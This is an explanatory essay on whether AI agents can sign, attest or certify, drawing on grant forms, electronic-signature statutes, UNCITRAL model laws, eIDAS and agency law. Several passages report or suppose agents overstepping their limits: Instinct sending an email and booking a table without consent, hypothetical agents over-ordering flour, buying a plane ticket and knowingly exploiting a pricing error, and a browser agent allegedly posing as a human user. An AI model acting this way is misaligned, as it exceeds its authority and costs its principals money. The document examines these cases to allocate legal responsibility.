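# What AI agents should be allowed to attest to, sign or certify

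## What signing, attesting and certifying each do

An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, made by a person or an institution for others to rely on. Tax returns, customs declarations, audit reports and rental applications all contain attestations. The relying party is whoever acts on the statement because they trust it. People usually attest by signing, but they also sign for other reasons. A tenant who signs a lease gives a binding signature, which adopts the document and accepts its obligations, even if the lease states no facts. A certification, such as an auditor's opinion, is an attestation that gets its weight from the office, licence or role of the person who gives it.

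These distinctions matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as submitting forms or making purchases without a person approving each step. An agent acts for a person or institution, called its principal. Much of the work that principals delegate ends in a signature, a declaration or a certificate, and whether the agent can properly finish the job depends on what that last step is. Everyday speech is little help, since "signing the form" can mean anything from clicking a button to swearing to a fact.

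### One grant application, seven acts

A small firm applying for a US federal grant will use Standard Form 424 as its cover sheet. A current copy is the *Application for Federal Assistance SF-424* (2026) from the CDFI Fund, a Treasury office that finances community lenders. The form has no box for an accountant or a notary, so suppose that the funder also wants certified accounts and a notary's confirmation of who signed, and that the firm seals the finished file with a cryptographic key.

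First, someone fills in the form with the firm's legal name, its tax number, the project's dates and the money the firm expects from each source. At this stage nobody outside the firm has seen the entries, and only the colleague who will sign relies on them. A careless clerk risks losing that colleague's trust or, at worst, being fired.

When the firm submits the application, it puts one version forward for a decision, and the agency relies on that text being settled. The *Instructions for Standard Form (SF) 424* have the agency date the application and bar applicants from using the form to send changes after the closing date unless the agency asks for them. The firm therefore risks being stuck with its mistakes.

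The signer performs several acts with one signature in box 21. The signer agrees to comply with the terms of any award the firm accepts. This agreement is binding, but it has no effect if the agency turns the firm down. The agency relies on it when it pays out, and the firm risks having to carry out the project on the agency's terms. The signer also signs on the firm's behalf. Under the *Instructions*, the signer must be the firm's authorized representative, and the firm must keep on file its governing body's authorization for that person to sign.

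With the same signature, the signer declares that the statements in the application are "true, complete and accurate to the best of my knowledge". This is an attestation about both the facts and the signer's knowledge of them. One of the statements is whether the applicant is delinquent on any federal debt. This question is about the organisation, not the person signing, so an honest signer has to check. The Appraisal Subcommittee, a federal body that makes grants through the same form, describes its applicants' certifications as material representations on which it will rely. In box 21 the signer acknowledges that false statements "may subject me to criminal, civil, or administrative penalties", so the risk is personal as well as corporate.

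A single signature often covers a list that mixes promises with statements of fact. In *Certifications and Representations*, the list that the US Department of Health and Human Services gives its grant applicants, the first item is a statement that the applicant has the legal authority and financial capability to run the project, and the second is a promise to give the agency access to the applicant's records. An applicant without legal authority makes a false statement when it signs, and nothing it does later makes that statement true. An applicant that promises access has said nothing false, and breaks the promise only if it later refuses access. An agent could be well placed to pass on a promise its principal has already made but badly placed to vouch for the principal's finances.

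Federal forms use the verb "certify" for all of this, but in the narrower sense set out above, the accountant is the first to certify anything. An accountant who certifies the firm's accounts tells the agency that a qualified outsider has examined them and reached a conclusion. The agency relies on that because it will not check the firm's books itself. The same sentence signed by the firm's director would carry less weight, because the director has no professional licence to lose and has an interest in the money.

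In a notarial act, a notary officially confirms such matters as a signer's identity and willingness, which is less than many people suppose. The agency, and later perhaps a court, can rely on the act if the signer denies having signed. It is not evidence that the budget adds up. The notary puts an official position at risk over a few facts that he or she can observe.

Finally, the firm's computer seals the finished file with a cryptographic key. Anyone who opens the file can then confirm that it came from a holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, lists electronic seals separately from electronic signatures in its text on trust services, which give assurance about the qualities of electronic data. The key exposes the firm to risk because whatever anyone seals with it will look like the firm's own work.

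On a screen, a signer can accept the terms of an award, vouch for the facts and acknowledge the penalties by ticking an "I agree" box and clicking. If an AI agent does this, it appears from the document to have done all three. Whether it actually did is a separate question for each act.

### What a signature is for

The most widely used legal account of a signature's functions comes from Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Where the law requires a person's signature, an electronic message can satisfy the requirement if someone uses a method that identifies the person and indicates that person's approval of the information in the message. The method must also be reliable enough, whatever technology it uses. The core functions of a signature are therefore identification and approval, and ink is one of several ways to achieve them.

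Identification and approval can occur separately. Logging in to a grants website identifies the account holder but doesn't show that they approve of anything, while an unsigned "fine by us" on a draft shows approval without identifying who gave it. Agents separate the two further, because an agent working inside its principal's account is automatically identified as the principal, even though the principal's approval may be only a general instruction given weeks earlier.

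A signature also protects the text and makes the signer pause. On paper it protects the text rather poorly, because a signature on page six doesn't stop someone from replacing page two. This is why careful people initial every page. The signer pauses because signing is a small ceremony, and form designers take advantage of this. Box 21 contains both the signature and the warning about criminal penalties, so that the signer sees the warning when signing.

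Legal scholars have long weighed formalities separately from the substance of a bargain. A standard starting point is Lon Fuller's 1941 article "Consideration and Form". Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, credits Fuller with originating a way of analysing contract questions through several formal and substantive considerations, with private autonomy (people's freedom to arrange their own affairs) as the first among equals. Kennedy himself reads every legal rule as a choice between conflicting considerations. A signature requirement, for example, slows people down and sometimes defeats a deal that both sides wanted, but it also leaves evidence and gives the signer a chance to think again. An agent that fills in the signature box at the end of a long task removes both the delay and the chance to think again.

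The Model Law on Electronic Signatures (UNCITRAL, 2001) sets criteria for technical reliability and basic rules of conduct for assessing the duties of the signatory, the relying party and any trusted third party. A relying party may therefore have to do some checking of its own.

### How a digital signature works

An electronic signature can be as simple as a name typed at the end of an email. A digital signature is specifically a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this data. Creating and checking one takes four steps.

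1. The signer's software runs the file through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one digit of the budget gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to build two files that share one.
2. The software combines the hash with the private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. The result is the digital signature, which travels with the file.
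3. The signer makes a matching public key available. Usually a third party vouches, in a digital certificate, that this public key belongs to this person or firm.
4. The recipient computes the hash of the file afresh, applies the public key to the signature, and sees whether the two results agree.

Small numbers can show how RSA, a long-established scheme, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the grant application hashes to 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The agency raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the budget in transit and the file now hashed to 5, the agency would still get 4 from the signature and the check would fail. Anyone can break this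 version by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and working out the private key from them. Real RSA signatures commonly use a number of more than 600 digits in place of 33, and they also add padding to the hash.

A successful check therefore proves that something with access to the private key applied it to this exact file. This protects the text from alteration far better than an ink signature does. It is not evidence that the text is true, since a false budget can be hashed and signed in the same way as an honest one. Nor does it prove that anybody read the file, understood it or meant to agree to it. The signature in the toy example is 16 whether the finance director computed it after studying the figures, a thief computed it with a stolen laptop, or an AI agent computed it at the end of a batch of forty applications. The name attached to the key is only as reliable as the third party's certificate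 and the owner's care in guarding the key.

### What agents can now do in people's accounts

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, give a fair idea of what agents can do at the end of that year. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager and, with the user's approval, complete purchases for US subscribers (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The payment tool for those purchases lets an agent pay without seeing the card details and requires a security check each time (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*).

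Some of this is already close to attestation. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Whoever makes such a request asserts that the customer bought that television at the stated price. The stakes are small, but the request has the same structure as box 21.

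According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set what a Dot may do on its own, and there is a separate check before it acts. Keverenge noted that custom rules can require approval for particular actions or block them, and that changing a password always stays with the user. These are the company's descriptions of its own product. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) relates press reports that another assistant, Instinct, overstepped. It sent an email for one investor without consulting her. Another investor asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel heads the AI governance group EqualAI, and in her view nobody has yet settled "what authorization means when the party acting is software".

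Agents already fill in forms, and the receiving organisation may not know that software is acting. Loosemore (2026) warned in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that agents working through a customer's ordinary browser session may be indistinguishable from the customer. An agency that receives the firm's application from the director's account would see an ordinary login.

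### Three questions for each act

Whether an agent should perform any one of these acts turns on three questions:

- Does the act count as someone's?
- Does it need a person's own knowledge or judgement?
- Can others check it?

The first is about attribution, the legal step that treats an act, including a program's act, as the act of a particular person. Without it, the relying party has nobody to hold responsible for the bargain. The firm's promise to comply with the award terms, for example, is worth having only if the agency can enforce it against the firm. A court might well attribute a false declaration to the firm, but that would not make it true.

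The acts differ in how much knowledge and judgement they require. Sealing a file requires neither, since a computer does all of it. Accepting terms requires authority, and the firm could decide in advance which terms it will accept. A declaration "to the best of my knowledge" is harder, because it refers to what a particular person knows. If the director has never looked at the debt question and the agent ticked "no", it is unclear whose knowledge is being declared. With the accountant, the relying party wants the judgement itself, so a correct figure that nobody had examined would not be what it asked for.

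The harder something is to check, the more the other two answers matter. Anyone with the public key can test a digital signature in a fraction of a second, so it matters little who or what produced it, provided the key was in the right hands. An agency can check a tax number against a register, but it has no similarly quick way to test whether the firm has the managerial capability to finish the project, or whether the signer believed it did. For those claims, the agency depends on somebody having looked. Agents' errors are not reliably noticed at present, either. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light and a security control detected only 11.

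## Contracts that an agent signs

US law has had rules since 1999 for software that makes promises on someone's behalf, as an AI agent would if it signed box 21 for the firm. The drafters' examples were a carmaker's computer that reorders parts and a bookseller's website that takes orders. Most of the legal difficulty with AI agents arises because, unlike those systems, they can agree to things that nobody planned for.

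### The two American statutes

The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form, create or deliver it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)). Section 7006 defines an electronic agent as a program or similar automated tool that can start a transaction, or react to another party's electronic messages or conduct, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual at the time". The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. An agent that waits for its user to review and approve each purchase is closer to an ordinary shopping website.

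Subsection (h) removes the objection that a program took part in making a contract, but it doesn't settle when the program's act is attributable to anyone. Much of the answer comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for the states. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it. New York's e-signature law neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them.

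Under section 2 of UETA, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record" and that is linked to that record. Clicking "I agree" is enough if the person intends it as a signature. According to the drafters' official comments, someone who uses a private cryptographic key only to get into a system has not signed anything, because they lack that intent.

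Under Section 9, a record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes the acts of the person's employees and software. In one of the comments' examples, a computer programmed to reorder stock sends a purchase order with its owner's name on it, and both the order and the signature are attributable to the owner. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* repeats this rule almost word for word. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

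### Does signing need a mind?

The definition of a signature gives a sceptic the materials for an argument that an agent cannot sign:

1. A mark is an electronic signature only if a person adopts it with the intent to sign the record.
2. An AI agent is not a person in law, and the law recognises no intent on its part.
3. When an agent clicks "I agree" on a document that its principal has never seen, no person intends to sign that document.
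4. So nobody has signed it.

The first premise is the statutory text in both E-SIGN and UETA. The second is also correct under current law. UETA's "person" covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities, and its comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with no volition. The second premise is about legal status, so it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model.

The third premise assumes that the principal must form the intent at the moment of signing, with the document in view. The comment on section 14 of UETA rejects that assumption, stating that when machines are involved, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". On this view, the principal formed the intent when deploying the agent, much as a manager who hands a clerk a signature stamp intends to be bound by what the clerk stamps.

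Courts had reached similar results without any statute. The Singapore Court of Appeal collected some of the English cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Lord Denning held in 1971 that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued within the insurers' parameters, even while the insurers were unaware of those policies.

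The sceptic's argument matters where another law requires a signed writing, as for a sale of land. But many everyday contracts need no signature, and for those the order need only be attributable to the buyer.

The reply is harder to defend when an agent accepts terms that nobody foresaw. Suppose a baker tells her agent to find a cheaper flour supplier and place a trial order. The supplier's website requires an account, and the agent clicks "I agree" to terms that commit customers to buying fifty sacks a month for a year.

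The baker intended to buy flour. She probably also intended to accept whatever standard terms came with it, since she would have clicked through them herself without reading. But it is a stretch to read "trial order" as an intent to buy six hundred sacks. The 1999 comments assumed software that works only within preset programming, so somebody has at least chosen the range of possible deals. The drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, but left the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

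Proskauer finds another weakness in the phrase "programing and use", which treats the intentions of the developer who programs the agent and the customer who uses it as one. The two would differ if, for example, the developer built the agent to favour a partner shop even when the shop's prices were poor.

The agent's acceptance still counts as the baker's signature, because she chose a process for accepting terms and set it going. If her not knowing what the document said meant that nobody had signed, she could keep the agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones, and suppliers would soon stop dealing with agents. But not every term necessarily binds her. Courts already have rules for people who click without reading, including rules about whether a term was reasonably visible and whether it is too one-sided to enforce. These rules are a better way to judge the twelve-month commitment than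 a theory about whose mind was present at the signing.

The supplier would also have to prove that the contract was properly formed. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, explains in *Challenging Electronic Assent* that this burden falls on whoever wants to enforce online terms. It cites the *Kauders* case, in which a court observed that clicking a button lacks the solemnity of signing a physical document. An agent's click has even less solemnity, and a warning in large red type, designed to catch a customer's eye, may do little when the reader is software. It remains open whether the software's reading of the page counts as notice to the customer.

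### An order for 100 instead of 10

The baker chooses a supplier and tells the agent to buy 10 sacks at $30 each. The agent orders 100 from the supplier's automated store, so the bill is $3,000 instead of $300.

Under UETA she is bound by default. The order is attributable to her because her software sent it, and under section 14 it doesn't matter that she never saw the number. UETA's comments treat software as a tool, and as a general rule whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results. If an employee had exceeded her instructions, a court would instead ask about actual and apparent authority.

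The best-known of the error rules in Section 10 does not help the baker. It releases an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly tell the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. If the baker had typed 100 into the supplier's website herself and the site had shown no confirmation screen, she could get out of the order, provided she had not started baking with the flour.

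Her agent's mistake is different, because the rule covers an error "made by the individual" and the official comment classes an agent's error as a system error, to be dealt with elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more generously, as letting people avoid purchases by their agents if they had no chance to correct an error. That reading would benefit consumers, but the rule's text and the comment both weigh against it. The rule wouldn't help the baker even if she had mistyped the number in her instruction to the agent, because it applies to errors people make in dealing with somebody else's software, and the agent is her own.

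Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors if the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. Suppose they agreed that the baker would register a ceiling on her orders and the supplier's system would hold anything above it. She registers a ceiling of 20 sacks, the supplier forgets to switch the check on, and the order for 100 goes through. She can avoid the order because she followed the procedure, the supplier didn't, and the procedure would have caught the error. If she never registered a ceiling, she cannot use this rule.

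Without such a procedure, the outcome depends on the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. Broadly, a party who alone was mistaken can escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and she did not bear the risk of it. The supplier would have reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 100 sacks if the baker had ordered 10 every Monday for two years, but not if this were her first order. The condition about risk may be harder for her to meet, since she let software spend her money without a limit on quantity. If she is held to the order, she may want to recover the $2,700 for the unwanted sacks from the agent's developer, but Proskauer notes that the terms of early agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did.

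### When nobody expected the outcome

UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Unlike the American statutes, it was written with AI in mind, and it expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. It has no force until a state enacts it.

Article 7 first attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed. If there is none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters and who benefited. The user need not have known what the system was doing, and a court need not determine the user's state of mind. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. The baker is therefore responsible for the order without anyone having to find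 an intention in her instruction, which avoids most of the sceptic's argument.

Under the optional Article 8, the supplier could not rely on the order if the baker could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The test of what she could have expected is objective, so she might fail it if the agent's developer had warned users about errors in quantities. Article 8 is optional because some of the people who prepared the law thought a special rule was unnecessary, and possibly harmful if it interfered with domestic contract law.

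*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft clauses that companies could put into their own agreements without waiting for legislation. The draft comes from a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), and ELI had not approved it as of May 2026. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first covers actions outside the limits stated in the contract, so an order for 100 sacks would qualify if the contract capped orders at 50. The second depends on what the parties could reasonably expect. The third covers any departure from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract, which could include an instruction to buy 10 sacks. A supplier would be rash to accept the third definition unless it could see the instruction,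 for example in a signed mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do.

### Whose knowledge counts

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, which makes it hard to apply when the other side is a program. *Quoine v B2C2* is a leading decision on this problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and accidentally cut its own pricing program off from outside market data. With few normal orders left on the exchange, Quoine's system forced two customers who had borrowed ether to buy it back at the best price available.

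B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed that price, 10 bitcoin per ether, as a fallback so that the software would keep running even if the exchange had no other orders. In 13 trades B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that the contracts were therefore void or voidable.

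The Singapore Court of Appeal, by a majority, found for B2C2 on the contract claim. Because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the judges examined what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The majority held that he did not have the required knowledge and had not acted unconscionably. It also held that the customers were not mistaken about a term of the contracts. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, but the majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade without such a final check.

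This method is hard to apply to an AI agent. Its developer trained the model for many uses and its user may have typed a single sentence, so neither had the particular offer in mind. But the court was also willing to consider what the person running the algorithm learned before the contract was made. If a user notices that an agent is exploiting a shop's pricing error and lets it carry on, that knowledge would therefore count against the user.

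The case is harder when only the agent notices the mistake. Suppose an agent writes in its log that a laptop's $9 price must be a typing error, then buys forty. If only human knowledge counts, the user keeps the laptops and has a reason never to read the log. The Singapore judges quoted two commentators, Low and Mik, who objected to a similar result, in which people who trade through software could never know of the other side's mistake and so the doctrine of mistake could never apply to them. It would be fairer to treat the user as knowing what the agent recorded, since the user benefits from the purchase. The Model Law contains no such rule. UNCITRAL considered a provision on state of mind, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use might show what a party knew, but left the matter to judges.

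### Signatures and seals in the European Union

In the United States a company can sign, because the statutory definition of a person includes corporations. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation (2014), only a natural person can be a signatory, and a legal person, such as a company, creates an electronic seal instead. Signatures and seals that meet the regulation's strictest requirements are called "qualified". A qualified signature is equivalent to a handwritten one, while a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and came from the company named in the seal.

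A seal is usually the better choice for a company's agent. If the agent uses the finance director's qualified signature, the document appears to carry her personal approval, though she may never have seen it. The regulation also requires that she be able to keep the means of signing under her sole control, which is hard to reconcile with software that signs without her involvement. A seal doesn't imply that any individual approved the document, so the agent can apply it to an invoice or an order confirmation without misleading anyone.

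However, a seal alone does not express agreement. eIDAS leaves the formation and validity of contracts to other law, so a sealed contract binds the company only if that law treats the agent's act as the company's. A seal is also not enough where a rule requires an individual's signature. A consumer's agent has no seal to apply, because only legal persons, such as companies, can create one.

### Shops that turn agents away

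None of these laws requires a shop to deal with an agent, and some businesses would rather not. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to do business electronically, and E-SIGN does not require private parties to accept electronic signatures.

Baker McKenzie wrote in 2026 that few US laws or judicial decisions mention AI agents explicitly. It describes an early test case about access to a website, which does not decide whether an agent can accept the site's terms. A large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent had entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court granted a preliminary injunction, rejecting at that stage the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to be on the site. The injunction has since been stayed pending an appeal.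 If the court's view prevails, a customer might be able to authorise an agent to accept a shop's terms but not to visit the page where they appear.

Reform in Europe has so far consisted of models for legislators. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe the rules as covering both the contract under which a consumer obtains an assistant and the effects of using it to make other contracts.

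### Documents the statutes leave out

UETA does not apply to transactions governed by the law on making wills, codicils (amendments to wills) or testamentary trusts. It also excludes much of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the articles on cheques and electronic funds transfers. It covers only transactions between two or more people, so it generally does not apply to documents that one person makes alone, such as a health care power of attorney.

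The U.S. Code also excludes adoption, divorce and other family matters from E-SIGN, along with court orders and official court documents. It excludes some notices too, such as a warning that a utility company is about to cut off someone's water, heat or power.

Under these exclusions, a person who relies on an electronic document cannot use E-SIGN or UETA to defend it and must look to the law on that kind of document. For a will, that law commonly requires witnesses and a testator of sound mind. The exclusions do not themselves prohibit electronic documents.

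## Acts that cannot be handed to someone else

A daughter who holds her father's power of attorney can usually sell his house for him, but in most legal systems she cannot make his will, even though both acts dispose of his property and involve a signature. Lawyers drew limits like this one for human helpers, and they are the natural place to start with AI agents.

### Ordinary delegation

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the standard summary of US common law on delegation. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

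An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This authority usually goes further than the literal instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight service, although others cost $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned a courier or a price, but the assistant likely had authority to choose the expensive service because there was so little direction and time.

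Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone may act for a principal, provided the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances don't count. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a man who bought scrap railcars using an email address at Recovery Express, which shared an office with his own firm. His cheque for about $115,757 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The seller lost because an email address shows some connection with a company but not what its holder may do. The court observed that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

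The other case, from 1917, concerned a record company whose agent hired singers for recitals. The company had told him to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he offered the unconditional fees normal in the trade. The company had to honour his terms, since the singers had no reason to suspect a limit that nobody in the business had heard of. A spending cap that a user types into an AI agent's settings resembles the record company's private instruction, because a shop that can't see the cap has no reason to respect it.

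A power of attorney puts an agent's actual authority in writing, so the agent can show it to banks and buyers. Where the law requires a signed record of an agent's authority, the principal can generally disown a deal made without one. At common law the power lapsed when the principal lost mental capacity, which is often when a family most needs it. Every US jurisdiction now lets people sign a "durable" power that remains in force after they lose capacity.

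In an English case of 1614, the court held that an attorney must act in the name of the principal, the person who gave the authority. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) collects this and many later cases, including an Illinois decision of 1827 on the usual way to sign a deed. The agent writes the principal's name and then adds his or her own, "as agent", so a reader can tell that someone else signed for the principal. An AI agent that types its user's name into a signature box normally doesn't add its own, so the reader can't tell that an agent signed.

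### Whether software can be an agent in law

An AI agent is probably not an "agent" in this legal sense. DeMott, like UETA's drafters, regards a program as its user's tool, like a typewriter or a fax machine, because only a legal person can be an agent. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to the relationship. It also cannot fear a lawsuit, and that fear is one of the main ways agency law deters misconduct by human agents.

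The label affects who pays. Desai and Riedl mention an imagined AI agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. A human assistant would have no actual authority to do this, since nobody could reasonably believe that the boss wanted it. The airline could hold the boss to the ticket only through apparent authority, perhaps because the boss had put the assistant in charge of travel. Otherwise, the assistant would be liable. If software buys the ticket, the purchase is, in DeMott's view, a malfunction of the user's own equipment. The user is then in the same position as the baker with her 100 sacks of flour, with no assistant to share the liability.

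So a company's software can commit it to contracts that some of its employees cannot. If Recovery Express's purchasing program had ordered the railcars, the seller would not have needed to show that a particular person had authority to buy them.

The seller also loses a protection when the buyer's agent is software. A human agent who conceals that he is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can sue him. Software cannot be a party, so if it doesn't identify its user, the seller has to find the user. A power of attorney likewise cannot appoint an AI model, although it can appoint a person who uses one. A man who sets up an AI agent to manage his money and then develops dementia therefore has no durable attorney, even if the software keeps paying his bills.

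One objection to comparing AI agents to typewriters is that agents have to interpret their instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user cannot say in advance which products to sell or how to market them, so the agent has to exercise discretion. Agency law requires a human agent in this position to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to go back and ask. Kolt suggests that AI agents will need similar rules of interpretation, and that designers could make them uncertain enough about their users' goals to seek clarification.

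This is a good argument for borrowing the standards of agency law, and Desai and Riedl similarly use them to specify the harms that engineers should prevent. It is a weaker argument for giving software the legal status of an agent, because a user who could say "my agent exceeded its authority" could shift the loss from a bad bargain onto software that has no money and cannot be sued.

### Why some acts stay personal

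Some acts cannot be delegated, even to a perfectly obedient human agent. Under the American Law Institute's rule, if the law makes an act non-delegable, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's, however broad the agent's power of attorney.

The main reason a person cannot delegate an oath is that it depends on personal knowledge. A court wants to hear what a witness saw and let the other side question her about it. Her lawyer could repeat her account word for word, but questioning him would test only how well he had memorised it.

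A legislator's vote is personal because the voters chose that individual's judgement and never agreed to a substitute. In 1855 an Attorney General compared the President's approval of a bill to a senator's vote, and held that no head of department "or any other person" could give that approval in the President's place. Shareholders, by contrast, routinely appoint proxies to vote their shares, because they vote to look after their own investments and may let anyone they choose do that for them.

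In a public election the law also has to protect voters from pressure. If a worker could hand over her vote, her employer could ask for it. An incorruptible AI agent would not remove this danger, because the employer could ask to see the instructions she gave it.

Wills combine several of these concerns. The choice of heirs is intimate, relatives may press for a share, and by the time anyone questions the will, the testator is dead and cannot explain it. Even so, the English Statute of Frauds of 1677 did not require testators to sign wills of land themselves. Another person could sign in the testator's presence and at his express direction, as long as three or four credible witnesses attested the will. A paralysed man could therefore have someone else sign his will, but he still had to choose his heirs himself.

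For some filings, the government mainly wants a named person it can hold responsible. Applicants for certain visas, for instance, must sign the form themselves even if someone else filled it in. A person who knows she will be held responsible for the contents has a reason to read them before signing.

AI agents weaken some of these reasons more than others. An agent that has sorted a firm's invoices for a year may know the accounts better than the director does, so the director's knowledge becomes a weak reason to require the director to act personally. But the agent can't go to prison, however much it knows, and its knowledge gives nobody a reason to accept its judgement in place of a senator's. Rules that rest only on knowledge are therefore the most likely to loosen as agents improve.

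### Deciding and applying the mark

A President who uses an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, is a modern counterpart to the testator who signs by someone else's hand. The US Constitution provides that if the President approves a bill "he shall sign it". In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, considered whether the President had to sign by hand.

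The opinion concluded that the President did not have to write his own signature on a bill. Its argument begins with the meaning of "sign" when the Constitution was drafted. Courts in England and America already accepted that people could sign by having someone else write their names. The Justice Department and earlier Attorneys General had applied the same understanding to official papers since 1824. The opinion also reasoned that if a principal may delegate both the decision to sign and the writing of the name, the principal may keep the decision and delegate only the writing. But it concluded that the President must personally decide whether to approve the bill.

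The older authorities required the principal to be present when someone else applied his signature, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The 1824 opinion allowed a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write to use a stamp if he kept it in his own possession and either applied it himself or had someone apply it in front of him. A court explained in 1848 that presence mattered because an absent principal has only his confidence that the helper will follow his directions and her word that she did.

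The Office of Legal Counsel answered that a specific authorisation can replace presence, because both keep the principal in control. For example, a 1954 Justice Department memorandum recommended that the President sign a memorandum naming the appointees before officials put a facsimile of his signature on the commissions of US marshals. He could then approve a whole batch with one real signature, having seen who was in it.

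An AI agent can apply a signature that a person has decided to give, or it can make that decision itself. If a director reads a declaration, approves it and tells her agent to put her signature on it, the agent is acting as an autopen. If she tells the agent to sign anything routine that arrives while she is on holiday, the agent is deciding what counts as routine. The signed page would look the same in both cases. The second arrangement may be acceptable for purchase orders, which she could have left to a deputy anyway, but it cannot work for an act that the law requires her to decide on personally.

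President Biden's autopen pardons put the distinction at the centre of a political fight. The case against them is weak where it relies on the signature. The Constitution's clause on pardons, unlike its clause on bills, doesn't mention signing. In *James Rosemond v. Richard Hudgins* (Agee, 2024), a federal appeals court took the view that clemency needs no writing at all. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reasoned from this that an autopen signature cannot be a legal defect. Copies of President Trump's pardons later drew attention for their apparently identical signatures, and the legal historian Frank Bowman told Fortune (2025) that validity depends on whether the president intended to grant the pardon.

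Trump's more serious allegation was about who had made the decisions. His June 2025 order for an investigation, quoted in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*, raised doubts about "the degree of Biden's awareness" of actions taken in his name. Biden answered that he had granted all the clemency orally and had "made every decision", as PolitiFact reported when it examined Trump's claim to have voided the pardons. He said staff used the autopen because so many people were involved.

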